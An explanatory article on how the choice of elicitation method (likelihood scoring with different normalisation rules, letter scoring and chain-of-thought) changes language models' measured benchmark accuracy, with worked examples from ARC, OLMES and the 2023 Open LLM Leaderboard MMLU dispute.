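# How the way of asking changes a language model's measured accuracy: likelihood scoring, multiple-choice prompts and chain-of-thought

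## Three ways of asking a model the same question

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. To measure a model's knowledge or reasoning, researchers give it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. They then report its accuracy, the percentage of questions for which the recorded answer is correct. To record an answer, they must decide what text the model receives, whether it may reason before answering, and how to extract an answer from its output. These choices, which are part of the test rather than the model, make up the elicitation method.

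Three methods are common. Likelihood scoring ranks the candidate answers by how probable the model makes each one as a continuation of the question. A multiple-choice prompt labels the candidates with letters, and the evaluator takes the model's choice of letter as its answer. With chain-of-thought, the model writes its reasoning before giving a final answer.

The way of asking can greatly change measured accuracy. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, most with four options. The models averaged 77.8% when the prompt included lettered options. They averaged 41.5% on the same questions when the prompt held only the question and the evaluators compared the probabilities of the answer texts.

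### Tokens and log-probabilities

All of these methods rely on the same operation, predicting the next token. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that software splits the input text (the prompt) into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To do this, the model produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of a token i with logit zᵢ as e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j.

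An evaluator can use these probabilities to generate text. The software picks a token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the text ends. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. The software can also draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, in which case the same question can get different answers on different runs.

The other use is to score a text that the evaluator already has. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who maintain a widely used evaluation library, set out the steps. The evaluator appends the candidate answer y to the prompt x and runs the model once over the whole string. The model returns a distribution at every position, so the evaluator can look up the probability of each answer token given everything before it. The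 probability of the whole answer is the product of these, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. The answer's probability is 0.1, and its log-probability is −0.69 + (−1.61) = −2.30. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the text is more probable. Each further token can only lower the sum, so longer answers tend to score lower. Evaluators often apply a correction for this, called normalisation.

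### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Which method suits a model depends partly on how it was trained. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it might continue the text after a question instead of answering it. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests and good responses, and tends to answer the question. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain-of-thought before its answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

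The Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, includes all three kinds of model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text and then made separate versions from it. Olmo 3 Instruct gives short, direct responses, while Olmo 3 Think writes a "thinking trace" and then a final answer. Their training overlaps somewhat, because the team deliberately mixed some instruction data and reasoning traces into a late stage of the base model's training.

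### Reading an accuracy figure

An accuracy figure means little without its chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. With k options, this is 1/k, so 25% for four options and 50% for two. On the 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge, random guessing would typically score within about a percentage point of 25%, so a score of 27% is very little evidence that a model does better than chance. When a question has no options, the chance level is close to zero.

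Differences between scores are best given in percentage points, which means subtracting one score from the other. The two averages that Lee and colleagues report differ by 36.3 points. Relative differences give different numbers and are easy to mistake for points. In its account of a 2023 dispute over one model's score on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, Hugging Face called the gap between 63.7% and 48.8% "a 30% difference", but the gap is 14.9 points.

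Reports also state how many solved examples the prompt contained. A few-shot prompt gives several questions with their correct answers before the question under test, while a zero-shot prompt has no examples. Without retraining the model, the examples show it what sort of continuation the evaluator expects, which matters most for base models. Few-shot prompts commonly contain five examples. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, specifies five hand-picked examples per benchmark and cites earlier work in which more than five made little difference.

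### The same question in three forms

Gu and colleagues illustrate the formats with a school science question from ARC. In slightly simpler wording, it asks which material makes up most of the Earth's core, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Under likelihood scoring, the zero-shot prompt is just this:

```
Question: Which material makes up most of the Earth's core?
Answer:
```

The evaluator appends each candidate in turn (" basalt", " iron", " magma", " quartz", each with its leading space) and computes its log-probability. If the four values were, say, −5.2, −1.1, −2.4 and −6.0, the recorded answer would be iron, which has the highest. The model generates no text, and its input never contains all four candidates together. When the software scores "iron", for example, the word "magma" appears nowhere in the input. The ARC question includes the phrase "which of the following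 materials", but in this format no list follows it. Gu and colleagues understandably call the format unnatural.

A multiple-choice prompt puts the candidates into the input:

```
Question: Which material makes up most of the Earth's core?
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

A direct answer, meaning one with no reasoning before it, should be the single letter B. The evaluator can obtain the letter in two ways. Letter scoring compares the next-token probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the highest, even if an unrelated token is more probable than all four. Alternatively, the evaluator lets the model write and looks for a letter in the text. *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, uses the second method. Its prompt includes the instruction "Respond with ONLY the letter A, B, C, or D", and a script extracts the first such letter from the response. A response without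 one counts as wrong.

For chain-of-thought, the evaluator can keep the question and the options and replace the last line with an instruction such as this:

```
Think step by step, then end with "The answer is" and a letter.
```

A typical output might run:

```
The core is very dense, and the Earth's magnetic field points to
a metal that conducts electricity. Basalt and quartz are common in
the crust and too light. Magma is molten rock, not metal.
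The answer is B.
```

A script then has to find the letter after the closing phrase, a step called answer extraction. A reasoning model would write similar text without the instruction, usually at greater length.

A model can also answer in free text, using its own words without seeing any options. Asked about the Earth's core, it might write "mostly iron, with some nickel", which is correct but does not match the string "iron". Biderman and colleagues use the term Key Problem for the difficulty that many wordings express the same answer and the best automatic tools for recognising this are language models. Multiple-choice questions became popular largely because they avoid this problem. Evaluators who use free text now often have another model mark the answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes having a model compare each response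 with a reference answer, provided that the question is specific enough to have only one right answer. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), three language models graded the free responses of six commercial systems.

### Three choices behind the names

Each of these methods combines three choices: whether the prompt shows the options, whether the model may reason first, and whether the evaluator reads the answer from probabilities or from written text. These choices can be made separately, though some combinations are so common that this is easy to miss. For example, an evaluator can let a model reason and then compare the probabilities of the four answer letters. Gu and colleagues mention a "hybrid" format that shows the options but scores the full answer texts instead of the letters.

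| Method | Options shown | Reasoning first | Answer read from | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring | No | No | Probability of each answer text | Cloze, completion, log-likelihood |
| Letter scoring | Yes | No | Probability of each letter | Symbol-based, likelihood-based, log-likelihood |
| Hybrid scoring | Yes | No | Probability of each answer text | Likelihood-based |
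| Multiple-choice prompt, direct written answer | Yes | No | Written text | Generation, prompting |
| Multiple-choice prompt with chain-of-thought | Yes | Yes | Written text | Generation, CoT |
| Free-text answering | No | Either | Written text | Free response, generative |

The inconsistent terms in the last column make published scores hard to compare. Lee and colleagues use "log-likelihood scoring" for both of the formats they compare, with and without lettered options. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a competition on Arabic and Islamic culture, calls its method "likelihood-based", but it uses letter scoring with every option in the prompt. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), a study of bias in language models, uses "log-likelihood" in much the same sense. In *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), "LL" means the probability of the correct answer alone. This is not an accuracy, because the evaluator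 never compares it with the probabilities of the wrong answers.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, add another variant. They had a language model turn each question and option into a statement, such as "The Earth's core consists mainly of iron", and took the statement with the lowest perplexity as the answer. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token, so a low value means a probable text.) They distinguish this from what they call standard likelihood-based scoring, in which the model sees the options. The distinction seems to matter, because in a preliminary check on 51 models, accuracy under the standard version rose with model size much as it did with prompting, whereas accuracy on the bare statements rose only slowly. Readers therefore can't tell which pattern to expect from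 the word "likelihood" in a methods section alone.

Separating the three choices also helps in judging what a comparison can show. If a developer reports a base model under likelihood scoring and its successor under a multiple-choice prompt with chain-of-thought, all three choices have changed along with the model, so any gain cannot be credited to reasoning alone. The two scores from Lee and colleagues are easier to interpret because both formats took the answer from probabilities and neither allowed reasoning. The formats differed in whether the prompt included the options and, with it, whether the evaluators compared letters or answer texts.

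### Why no single method has won

Evaluators use likelihood scoring because base models only continue text and, given a bare exam question, may well produce another one. According to Gu and colleagues, the cloze format was introduced in the evaluation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, because the model did much better with it than with lettered options. Biderman and colleagues still recommend probability-based methods for small or weak models, since these can rank answers sensibly before they can write a usable response. Such methods also take little compute, because the model needs only one pass per candidate answer, while a written answer takes one step for every token.

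These methods often can't be used with closed services, which sell access to a model over the internet. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can read every logit. Raza and colleagues note that some closed services return log-probabilities only for the few most probable tokens at each position, and others return none. The evaluator then has only the written text to score. Raza and colleagues advise recording the switch from log-probabilities to text and keeping scores from the two methods separate in comparisons.

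The first token a reasoning model generates after the prompt begins its reasoning, so the probabilities of the four answer letters at that point may be a poor guide to its eventual answer. Evaluators can instead read the answer from the generated text, but only if the model has enough tokens to finish. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode on mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens per response. The reasoning used all 256 tokens, so the average answer length was zero.

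Evaluators often fit the method to the model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense in more than 100 languages, provides likelihood scoring for base models and written answers for instruction-tuned ones, and reports results for closed commercial systems with thinking switched on. This is sensible because each kind of model gets a test it can take. But a base model's score and a commercial system's score on the same benchmark may differ partly because the evaluators asked in different ways.

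## Scoring each candidate answer by its likelihood

In likelihood scoring, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to each candidate's tokens after the question, usually adjusts the total, and records the candidate with the highest result as the model's answer. The adjustment causes most of the difficulty, because evaluators can make it in several ways that often give different answers.

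Scoring four candidates takes at most four runs of the model. Biderman and colleagues point out that a one-token candidate needs no run of its own, because its log-probability already appears in the output for any other candidate, at the position right after the question.

The chosen answer only needs a higher likelihood than the other candidates. It can be a text that the model would almost never write, with a probability of one in a million, as long as the others are less likely.

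### Four rules and a worked example

Gu and colleagues list four common scoring rules. Here a is the candidate answer, q is the question, and u is a neutral prompt, such as "Answer:" with no question before it.

- None (the raw rule): log P(a | q)
- Per token: log P(a | q) ÷ number of tokens in a
- Per character: log P(a | q) ÷ number of characters in a
- Pointwise mutual information (PMI): log P(a | q) − log P(a | u)

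Dividing by length is meant to correct the raw total's bias towards short candidates. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a study of test setups for base models, describes PMI as a way to remove the bias towards texts that are probable whatever the question. PMI's subtraction leaves only the change that the question makes to the candidate's log-probability.

An invented example with three candidates shows how much can depend on the rule:

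| Candidate | Log-probability after the question (raw) | Tokens | Characters | Log-probability without the question | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | **−4** | 1 | 4 | −7 | −4.0 | −1.0 | 3 |
| Y | −6 | 3 | 20 | −8 | **−2.0** | **−0.3** | 2 |
| Z | −9 | 2 | 10 | −15 | −4.5 | −0.9 | **6** |

The raw rule selects X, both length rules select Y, and PMI selects Z. After the question, X is about 150 (e⁵) times as probable as Z. PMI still selects Z because the question multiplies Z's probability by about 400 (e⁶), compared with 20 for X and 7 for Y. Whether the same model gets this question right therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the answer key.

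Published tables don't always identify the scoring rule. The library that Biderman and colleagues maintain reports accuracy under the raw rule as "acc" and under a length-corrected rule as "acc_norm". The length-corrected rule divides by the answer's length in bytes, which for plain English text equals its length in characters.

### GPT-3 and the problems with length

The practice of choosing a rule for each task goes back at least to GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, used likelihood scoring with the per-token rule for most multiple-choice tasks. For ARC, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and RACE (English reading exams), it instead divided the completion's probability after the question by its probability after a bare "Answer:" or "A:", which is PMI without the logarithm. This rule was used because it scored higher on questions set aside for tuning. In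 two-way classification tasks, the paper also replaced labels such as 0 and 1 with words such as "False" and "True".

*Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) rejects the per-token rule because it "trades a bias toward short options for a bias toward predictable ones". Suppose " Los" has a log-probability of −5 and " Angeles", which is nearly certain after it, has −0.1. Their average is −2.55, so " Los Angeles" would beat the one-token answer " Chicago" at −3, although " Chicago" is about eight times as probable. Dividing each answer's total log-probability by its number of characters, including the leading space, would favor " Chicago".

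*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports the same fault in a grammar test where the model had to match a verb to its subject. Some singular verbs took two tokens while their plurals took one. After the early stages of training, the averaged score of the two-token singular was always higher than that of the one-token plural. On those verbs, the averaged score is very weak evidence of whether the model has learned agreement.

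Biderman and colleagues note that a byte count, unlike a token count, doesn't depend on how a particular model splits text. Gu and colleagues reply that this hardly matters here, since the evaluator only ranks candidates within one model. They seem to be right. They also point out that counting characters favors "yes" in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. With the leading space, " yes" has four characters and " no" has three. If their log-probabilities are −1.2 and −1.0, the raw rule gives "no", but the character rule gives "yes" (−0.30 against −0.33). About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so favoring "yes" can raise a score without measuring any more reading ability. For the small model OLMo-1B, the character rule raised accuracy from 51.3% to 56.0%, which is still below the score from always answering "yes".

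### Surface form competition

Length is one reason a correct answer can have a low probability. Another is surface form competition, the division of probability among different wordings of the same answer, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model that favors the right answer will put much of its probability on wordings that aren't listed, such as "Bathtub" or "A bathtub". Because its probabilities for all possible texts sum to one, little is left for "Whirlpool bath", and "Puddle" may get more.

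Even a trivial change in an answer's wording can greatly change its likelihood. One question in COPA, a test of cause and effect, asks why a bar closed. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the first wording was about 55 times as probable as the second.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a version of PMI as the remedy. They found that a model's estimates of a text's probability with no context "vary wildly", so they estimated it after a short prompt instead. The prompt is suited to the task and is usually the end of the question. For "The bar closed because", it is just "because". They tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes on 16 test sets. PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. The largest GPT-3 scored 33.2% on OpenBookQA with the raw rule, 43.8% with the per-token rule and 58.0% with PMI.

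However, PMI did badly on some tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, the largest GPT-3 scored 77.2% per token but only 53.5% with PMI. The wrong endings are machine-written and often strange even without the passage, so an ending's plausibility on its own is useful evidence, and PMI subtracts some of it. On ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, the raw rule was best, scoring 73.5% against 63.3% for PMI. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because many of the correct answers are stock phrases.

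Holtzman and colleagues also tried to show that competition between wordings caused the low raw scores. They reversed the COPA questions, so that each candidate became the start of the text and the model scored one fixed continuation ("so the bar closed"). With a single continuation, no wordings compete, and all the rules except the one that ignores the context must give the same answer. They report that raw scoring does better on the reversed questions, but their numbers support this only weakly. Raw accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed level for one and fell for three, including the largest (from 85.2% to 83.6%). Competition between wordings clearly exists, but this experiment doesn't establish that it explains most of PMI's advantage.

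PMI also raises a theoretical worry. By Bayes' rule, P(a | q) / P(a) equals P(q | a) / P(q), and P(q) is the same for every candidate, so ranking candidates by PMI means ranking them by how probable they make the question. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) observe in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that an answer that fits many questions then gets an artificially low score, because P(q | a) is spread across all of them.

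### Why more probability on the listed answers may not help

If unlisted wordings take probability away from the correct answer, getting the model to put more probability on the listed answers might raise accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this. They summed the probabilities of all the listed answers. One minus that sum is the most probability that unlisted wordings could have taken.

Competition can't change the recorded answer when the probability not assigned to any candidate is smaller than the gap between the top two candidates. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

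Wiegreffe and colleagues ran six models on MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options). They used three prompts: the question alone, the question with the options in a sentence, and the question with lettered options. With one solved example, the lettered prompt raised the total probability of the listed answers to nearly 100% for every model, but this did not always raise accuracy. Two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the question alone, although the listed answers had the least probability under that prompt. Across prompts and numbers of examples on MMLU, the rank correlation between accuracy and the probability of the listed answers was −0.84 for both models. It was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, which had both had further training on instructions.

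This is because accuracy depends only on the order of the candidates, and doubling the probability of all four doesn't change which is most likely. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the effects of the question and the options separately on MMLU, with no solved examples. Showing the options without the question raised the average probability on them from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised it by only 3 more points, but raised accuracy by about 12. So the options show which texts are acceptable answers, and the question does more to make the correct one the most likely.

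In these experiments PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options, and it generally reduced accuracy for the strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advised evaluators to give base models the question alone and normalise, and to give instruction-tuned models lettered options without normalising. The advice for base models came from tests on three models that are now old. Gu and colleagues later found that stronger base models do better on many tasks with lettered options. The result on PMI has held up better, although PMI is not the best rule for every task even when the prompt leaves out the options.

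### How OLMES chose a rule for each task

For their OLMES standard, Gu and colleagues tested all four rules on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and chose one rule for each of ten tasks. The table gives the average accuracy under each rule, in percent. The last column shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was, on average, under the chosen rule than under the best rule for each model.

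| Task | None | Per token | Per character | PMI | Rule chosen | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 | PMI | 0.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 | Per character | 0.1 |
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 70.5 | None | 1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 | PMI | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 | Per character | 0.0 |
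| MMLU | 39.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.2 | Per character | 0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 | PMI | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 | Per character | 0.2 |
| Social IQA | 51.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 53.0 | Per character | 0.1 |
| WinoGrande | – | – | – | – | None | 0.0 |

PIQA tests physical common sense, and Social IQA tests understanding of social situations. WinoGrande asks what a pronoun-like blank refers to. For this test, the evaluator puts each option into the prompt and scores the same ending every time, so the rule makes no difference.

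Gu and colleagues considered more than the top score when choosing a correction. They reserved PMI for tasks whose answers contain unexpected wordings, because it needs extra runs of the model to score each candidate without the question. For BoolQ they chose no correction, because they attributed the character rule's small advantage to the spelling of "yes" and "no". BoolQ is also the task where their choice fell furthest below the top score on average.

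The differences between rules are far larger than these losses. On OpenBookQA, average accuracy is 21 points higher with PMI than with the raw rule, but on PIQA, PMI scores more than 13 points below the character rule. No single rule works well on all ten tasks, but choosing one sensible rule for each task gets nearly all of the available accuracy.

Gu and colleagues measured the losses on the same models they had used to choose the rules, so the losses for other models may be larger. Their detailed results show signs of this. On MMLU, PMI was narrowly best for eight of the weaker models, but the character rule was best for the five strongest. On CommonsenseQA, PMI lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 4.3 points. Also, "best" here means highest-scoring, and the BoolQ case shows that a higher score can come from an accident of spelling.

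Other researchers have adopted these choices. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses PMI for the same three tasks and the character rule for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA and Social IQA. A shared standard also stops each team from picking the rule that suits its own model.

### Room to pick a favourable score

In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024), Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues compared scoring methods on four models, using a single test of non-literal language such as irony, metaphor and indirect requests. For likelihood scoring alone, they computed five scores, including the raw probability, length averages and versions corrected for the candidate's probability without the question. They also tried letter scoring, free-text answering, ratings of each option on a five-point scale, and a measure of similarity between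 the model's internal representations of the question and answer.

Accuracy depended on the method, and the ranking of the methods varied between models. Letter scoring did best for three of the four models, while free-text answering was slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The choice of method and score seemed to matter most for the weaker models. Each type of language had only 20 to 40 questions, so a single question shifts accuracy by 2.5 to 5 percentage points, and some of the variation between types may be noise. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that the freedom to choose a method and score can lead researchers to overstate results, even unintentionally, and suggest registering the analysis in advance.

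The freedom can go well beyond four rules. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) uses a score with two adjustable weights, λ and α:

score = (1 − λ) × PMI + λ × log P(a | q) + α × length of a

When α is zero, a λ of 1 gives the raw rule and a λ of 0 gives PMI. The researchers searched for the best weights for their own models in each language and task, then applied the same weights to two of the comparison models for comparability. They published the weights. But weights that are optimal for one model are likely to favor it in a comparison.

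*Consistency Without Alignment* has a better safeguard. It fixed PMI as the main rule in advance, recomputed every finding with the raw total and the per-token average, and labelled any finding that held under only one rule. The extra scoring takes almost no compute, because the raw and per-token scores come from the same run of the model.

### Questions that the method cannot ask

Some questions make sense only if the prompt lists the options. Holtzman and colleagues mention "all of the above", and Gu and colleagues mention "none of the above". When the software scores "none of the above", the prompt contains the question but not the other options. The phrase's probability therefore reflects how often it follows exam questions in general, and no normalisation rule corrects this.

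Questions that begin "which of these" can fail less visibly. Suppose a question asks which of these planets is the largest, with the options Mars, Venus, Earth and Mercury. Without the list, the best answer is Jupiter. The model may still rank Earth above the other three, but it would be answering a different question. Omitting the list does less harm when the correct option is also the natural answer without it, as with iron and the Earth's core.

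Evaluators still use the method despite these limits because it works on weak base models, including those still in training. Gu and colleagues found that OLMo-7B-0424, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while likelihood scoring showed progress before then. Developers need a signal that early to compare training recipes without using much compute.

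The method also avoids some problems of written answers. In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, a test of graduate-level mathematics, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) note that a script can miss a correct answer inside a wordy sentence, random sampling can change the result, and the order of the options can affect the model's choice. Likelihood scoring needs no answer extraction or sampling, and the order of the options can't matter when the prompt leaves them out.

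### Practical traps

A stray space can change the result. Most tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat " iron" with a leading space and "iron" as different tokens. If the prompt ends in "Answer: " with a trailing space and the candidate is "iron", the combined token sequence is one that rarely appeared in training. Evaluators usually fix this by ending the prompt at the colon and starting the candidate with the space. Biderman and colleagues' library moves a trailing space into the candidate automatically. Under the character rule, evaluators must also decide whether to include that space in the candidate's length, as OLMES does.

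A similar problem arises when a prompt ends partway through a normal token. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenisers, describes a fix for generated text. The software removes the affected tokens from the end of the prompt and forces the model to write the same text again before it continues.

Some models need a special token at the start of every input. Gu and colleagues give Google's Gemma family as an example, and an evaluator who leaves the token out is testing the model on unfamiliar input. PMI scores can also change with the choice of neutral prompt, which Biderman and colleagues say could be an empty string, a start token alone or a phrase such as "Answer:".

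One candidate may also be the beginning of another, as "iron" is of "iron ore". If the tokens of "iron ore" begin with those of "iron", its probability is that of "iron" multiplied by that of " ore" coming next, so it can't be more probable than "iron". The raw rule will therefore never pick "iron ore" as the sole winner. When two candidates have nearly equal scores, a different graphics processor or batch size can reverse their order through rounding, so small differences between runs don't necessarily mean a mistake.

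The most serious obstacle is that many commercial services hide the probabilities. Access can also end. After Tsvilodub and colleagues finished their study, OpenAI withdrew the two GPT models they had tested, so nobody can repeat that part of the work. Raimondi and colleagues dealt with hidden probabilities by scoring open-weight and closed models differently. For open-weight models, they ranked the three candidate answers by per-token likelihood. They showed closed models the options and asked for a label, counting any badly formatted reply as wrong. One table lists both sets of results, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 90.9% and the open-weight Qwen3-Coder 30B at 89.4%. Raimondi and colleagues take the table as evidence that open models are closing the gap. But these two models were scored by different methods, so the 1.5-point difference can't show how large the gap is, or even which model is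 better at the mathematics.

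## Showing the options and reading off a letter

With a multiple-choice prompt, every candidate answer is a single letter, so the evaluator has no differences in length to correct and no scoring rule to choose. Solved examples in the same layout usually come before the question under test. Here is a prompt with one example:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Earth
C. Mars
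D. Mercury
Answer: D

Question: Which material makes up most of the Earth's core?
A. basalt
B. iron
C. magma
D. quartz
Answer:
```

Letter scoring needs only one run of the model per question, however many options there are. But the model must both identify the correct answer and match it to its letter, whether the evaluator compares the letters' probabilities or has the model write a letter.

### Tying an answer to its letter

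To get the second question right, the model has to recognise iron as the answer, find it in the list and output its label. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) calls this ability to tie options to labels "multiple choice symbol binding". It shows GPT-3 failing at this on a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans. GPT-3's most probable letter was A when pizza came first, and it was still A after French beans were moved to first place and pizza to last.

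To measure the skill, they ask each question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options). The question's Proportion of Plurality Agreement (PPA) is the share of orders in which the model picks the option it picks most often. If the model picks iron in 18 of the 24 orders, the PPA is 75%. A model that always answers A gets 25%, the lowest possible value, because each option comes first in six of the 24 orders. PPA doesn't depend on which option is correct, so a model that always picks the same wrong option gets 100%.

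Robinson and colleagues tested models on 100 OpenBookQA questions. Codex (GPT-3 trained further on code) and the larger InstructGPT (GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions) had by far the highest PPA. GPT-3's PPA was about half as high, and GPT-2 and a smaller InstructGPT stayed close to 25%. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised PPA. Training on code may teach the skill because programs often refer to things by a label or a position in a list. However, CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, did no better than GPT-2.

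PPA doesn't isolate binding completely. A model that gives two options similar probabilities may switch between them when the order changes, even if it matches letters to options perfectly. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models and found that answers changed with the order mainly on questions where the top two options had nearly equal probabilities.

Robinson and colleagues then compared likelihood scoring with letter scoring on three tests. The table gives accuracy in percent, with likelihood scoring before each arrow and letter scoring after it. The likelihood figures use whichever of three scoring rules did best. StoryCloze asks for the right ending to a short story, and RACE-m is the middle-school part of RACE.

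| Model | OpenBookQA | StoryCloze | RACE-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4 → 41.4 | 76.4 → 70.8 | 57.2 → 50.2 |
| InstructGPT | 58.4 → 77.4 | 82.4 → 97.6 | 66.8 → 89.6 |
| Codex | 65.6 → 83.0 | 84.0 → 97.4 | 67.0 → 89.2 |

On OpenBookQA, Codex leads GPT-3 by 8 points under likelihood scoring and by 42 points under letter scoring. The larger gap probably reflects GPT-3's weak binding of letters to answer options more than any lack of science knowledge.

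Across 20 datasets, letter scoring raised Codex's accuracy by an average of 8.3 points with no examples, 12.2 with one and 9.7 with several. With several examples, likelihood scoring still did better on AG News (sorting news by topic), PIQA, RiddleSense (riddles) and WinoGrande. All of these except PIQA tend to have short answers, often a single word, so wording distorts an answer's likelihood less. The largest gain, 44.3 points on the reading test Cosmos QA, is probably due in large part to odd spacing in that dataset's answers, which makes the text improbable but hardly affects the choice of a letter. To check for this kind of effect, Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the capitals in every option on the three tests in the table, which lowered accuracy by an average of 12.4 points with likelihood scoring and 1.3 with letter scoring.

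### The 2023 MMLU leaderboard dispute

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. To find out why, Hugging Face ran eight models through three evaluation programs: the Berkeley MMLU team's original code, which Meta had adapted; Stanford's HELM; and the Evaluation Harness, the library that Biderman and colleagues maintain and that the leaderboard used.

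All three programs gave the model five solved examples and nearly the same prompt. The original code and HELM began the prompt with a line naming the subject, which the Harness left out. HELM and the Harness wrote "Question:" before each question, and only the Harness wrote "Choices:" before the options.

The programs differed more in how they read the answer. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model generate an answer and checked whether it was the right letter. The Harness computed the probability of each letter together with the full text of its option, such as "B. iron". The table gives the resulting accuracies in percent.

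| Model | Letter probabilities (original code) | Generated letter (HELM) | Letter plus answer text (Harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

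LLaMA-65B scored highest under the original code and HELM, but Falcon-40B scored higher under the Harness. Falcon-7B scored lowest under the original code but just above LLaMA-7B under the Harness.

Given the same prompt, the original code and HELM can disagree only when some other token is more probable than all four letters. In Hugging Face's example, the model's most probable next token is "Zygote". The original code still awards the point if the right letter is more probable than the other three, while HELM marks the answer wrong. With five examples in the prompt, such cases seem to have been rare, since the two columns never differ by more than 2.4 points. On identical prompts HELM could never give a higher score than the original code, because a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. But HELM gave the higher score for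 five of the eight models, so some of the difference must have another cause. The small differences in wording, or in the order of the examples, may be responsible.

The Harness result follows from the way its probability splits in two:

P(letter and text) = P(letter) × P(text | letter)

If the model copied each option perfectly after its letter, the second factor would be 1 for every option and the Harness would agree with the original code. But the model copies imperfectly, so the second factor shrinks with each token. Suppose the model gives A, the right answer, a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3. Option A has 20 tokens, option B has four, and the model copies each token with probability 0.95. Then A's total is 0.5 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.18, and B's is 0.3 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.24, so the Harness records B. The Harness could also divide each option's log-probability by its number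 of tokens, but that can favor long options, because it averages a letter's low log-probability over more tokens.

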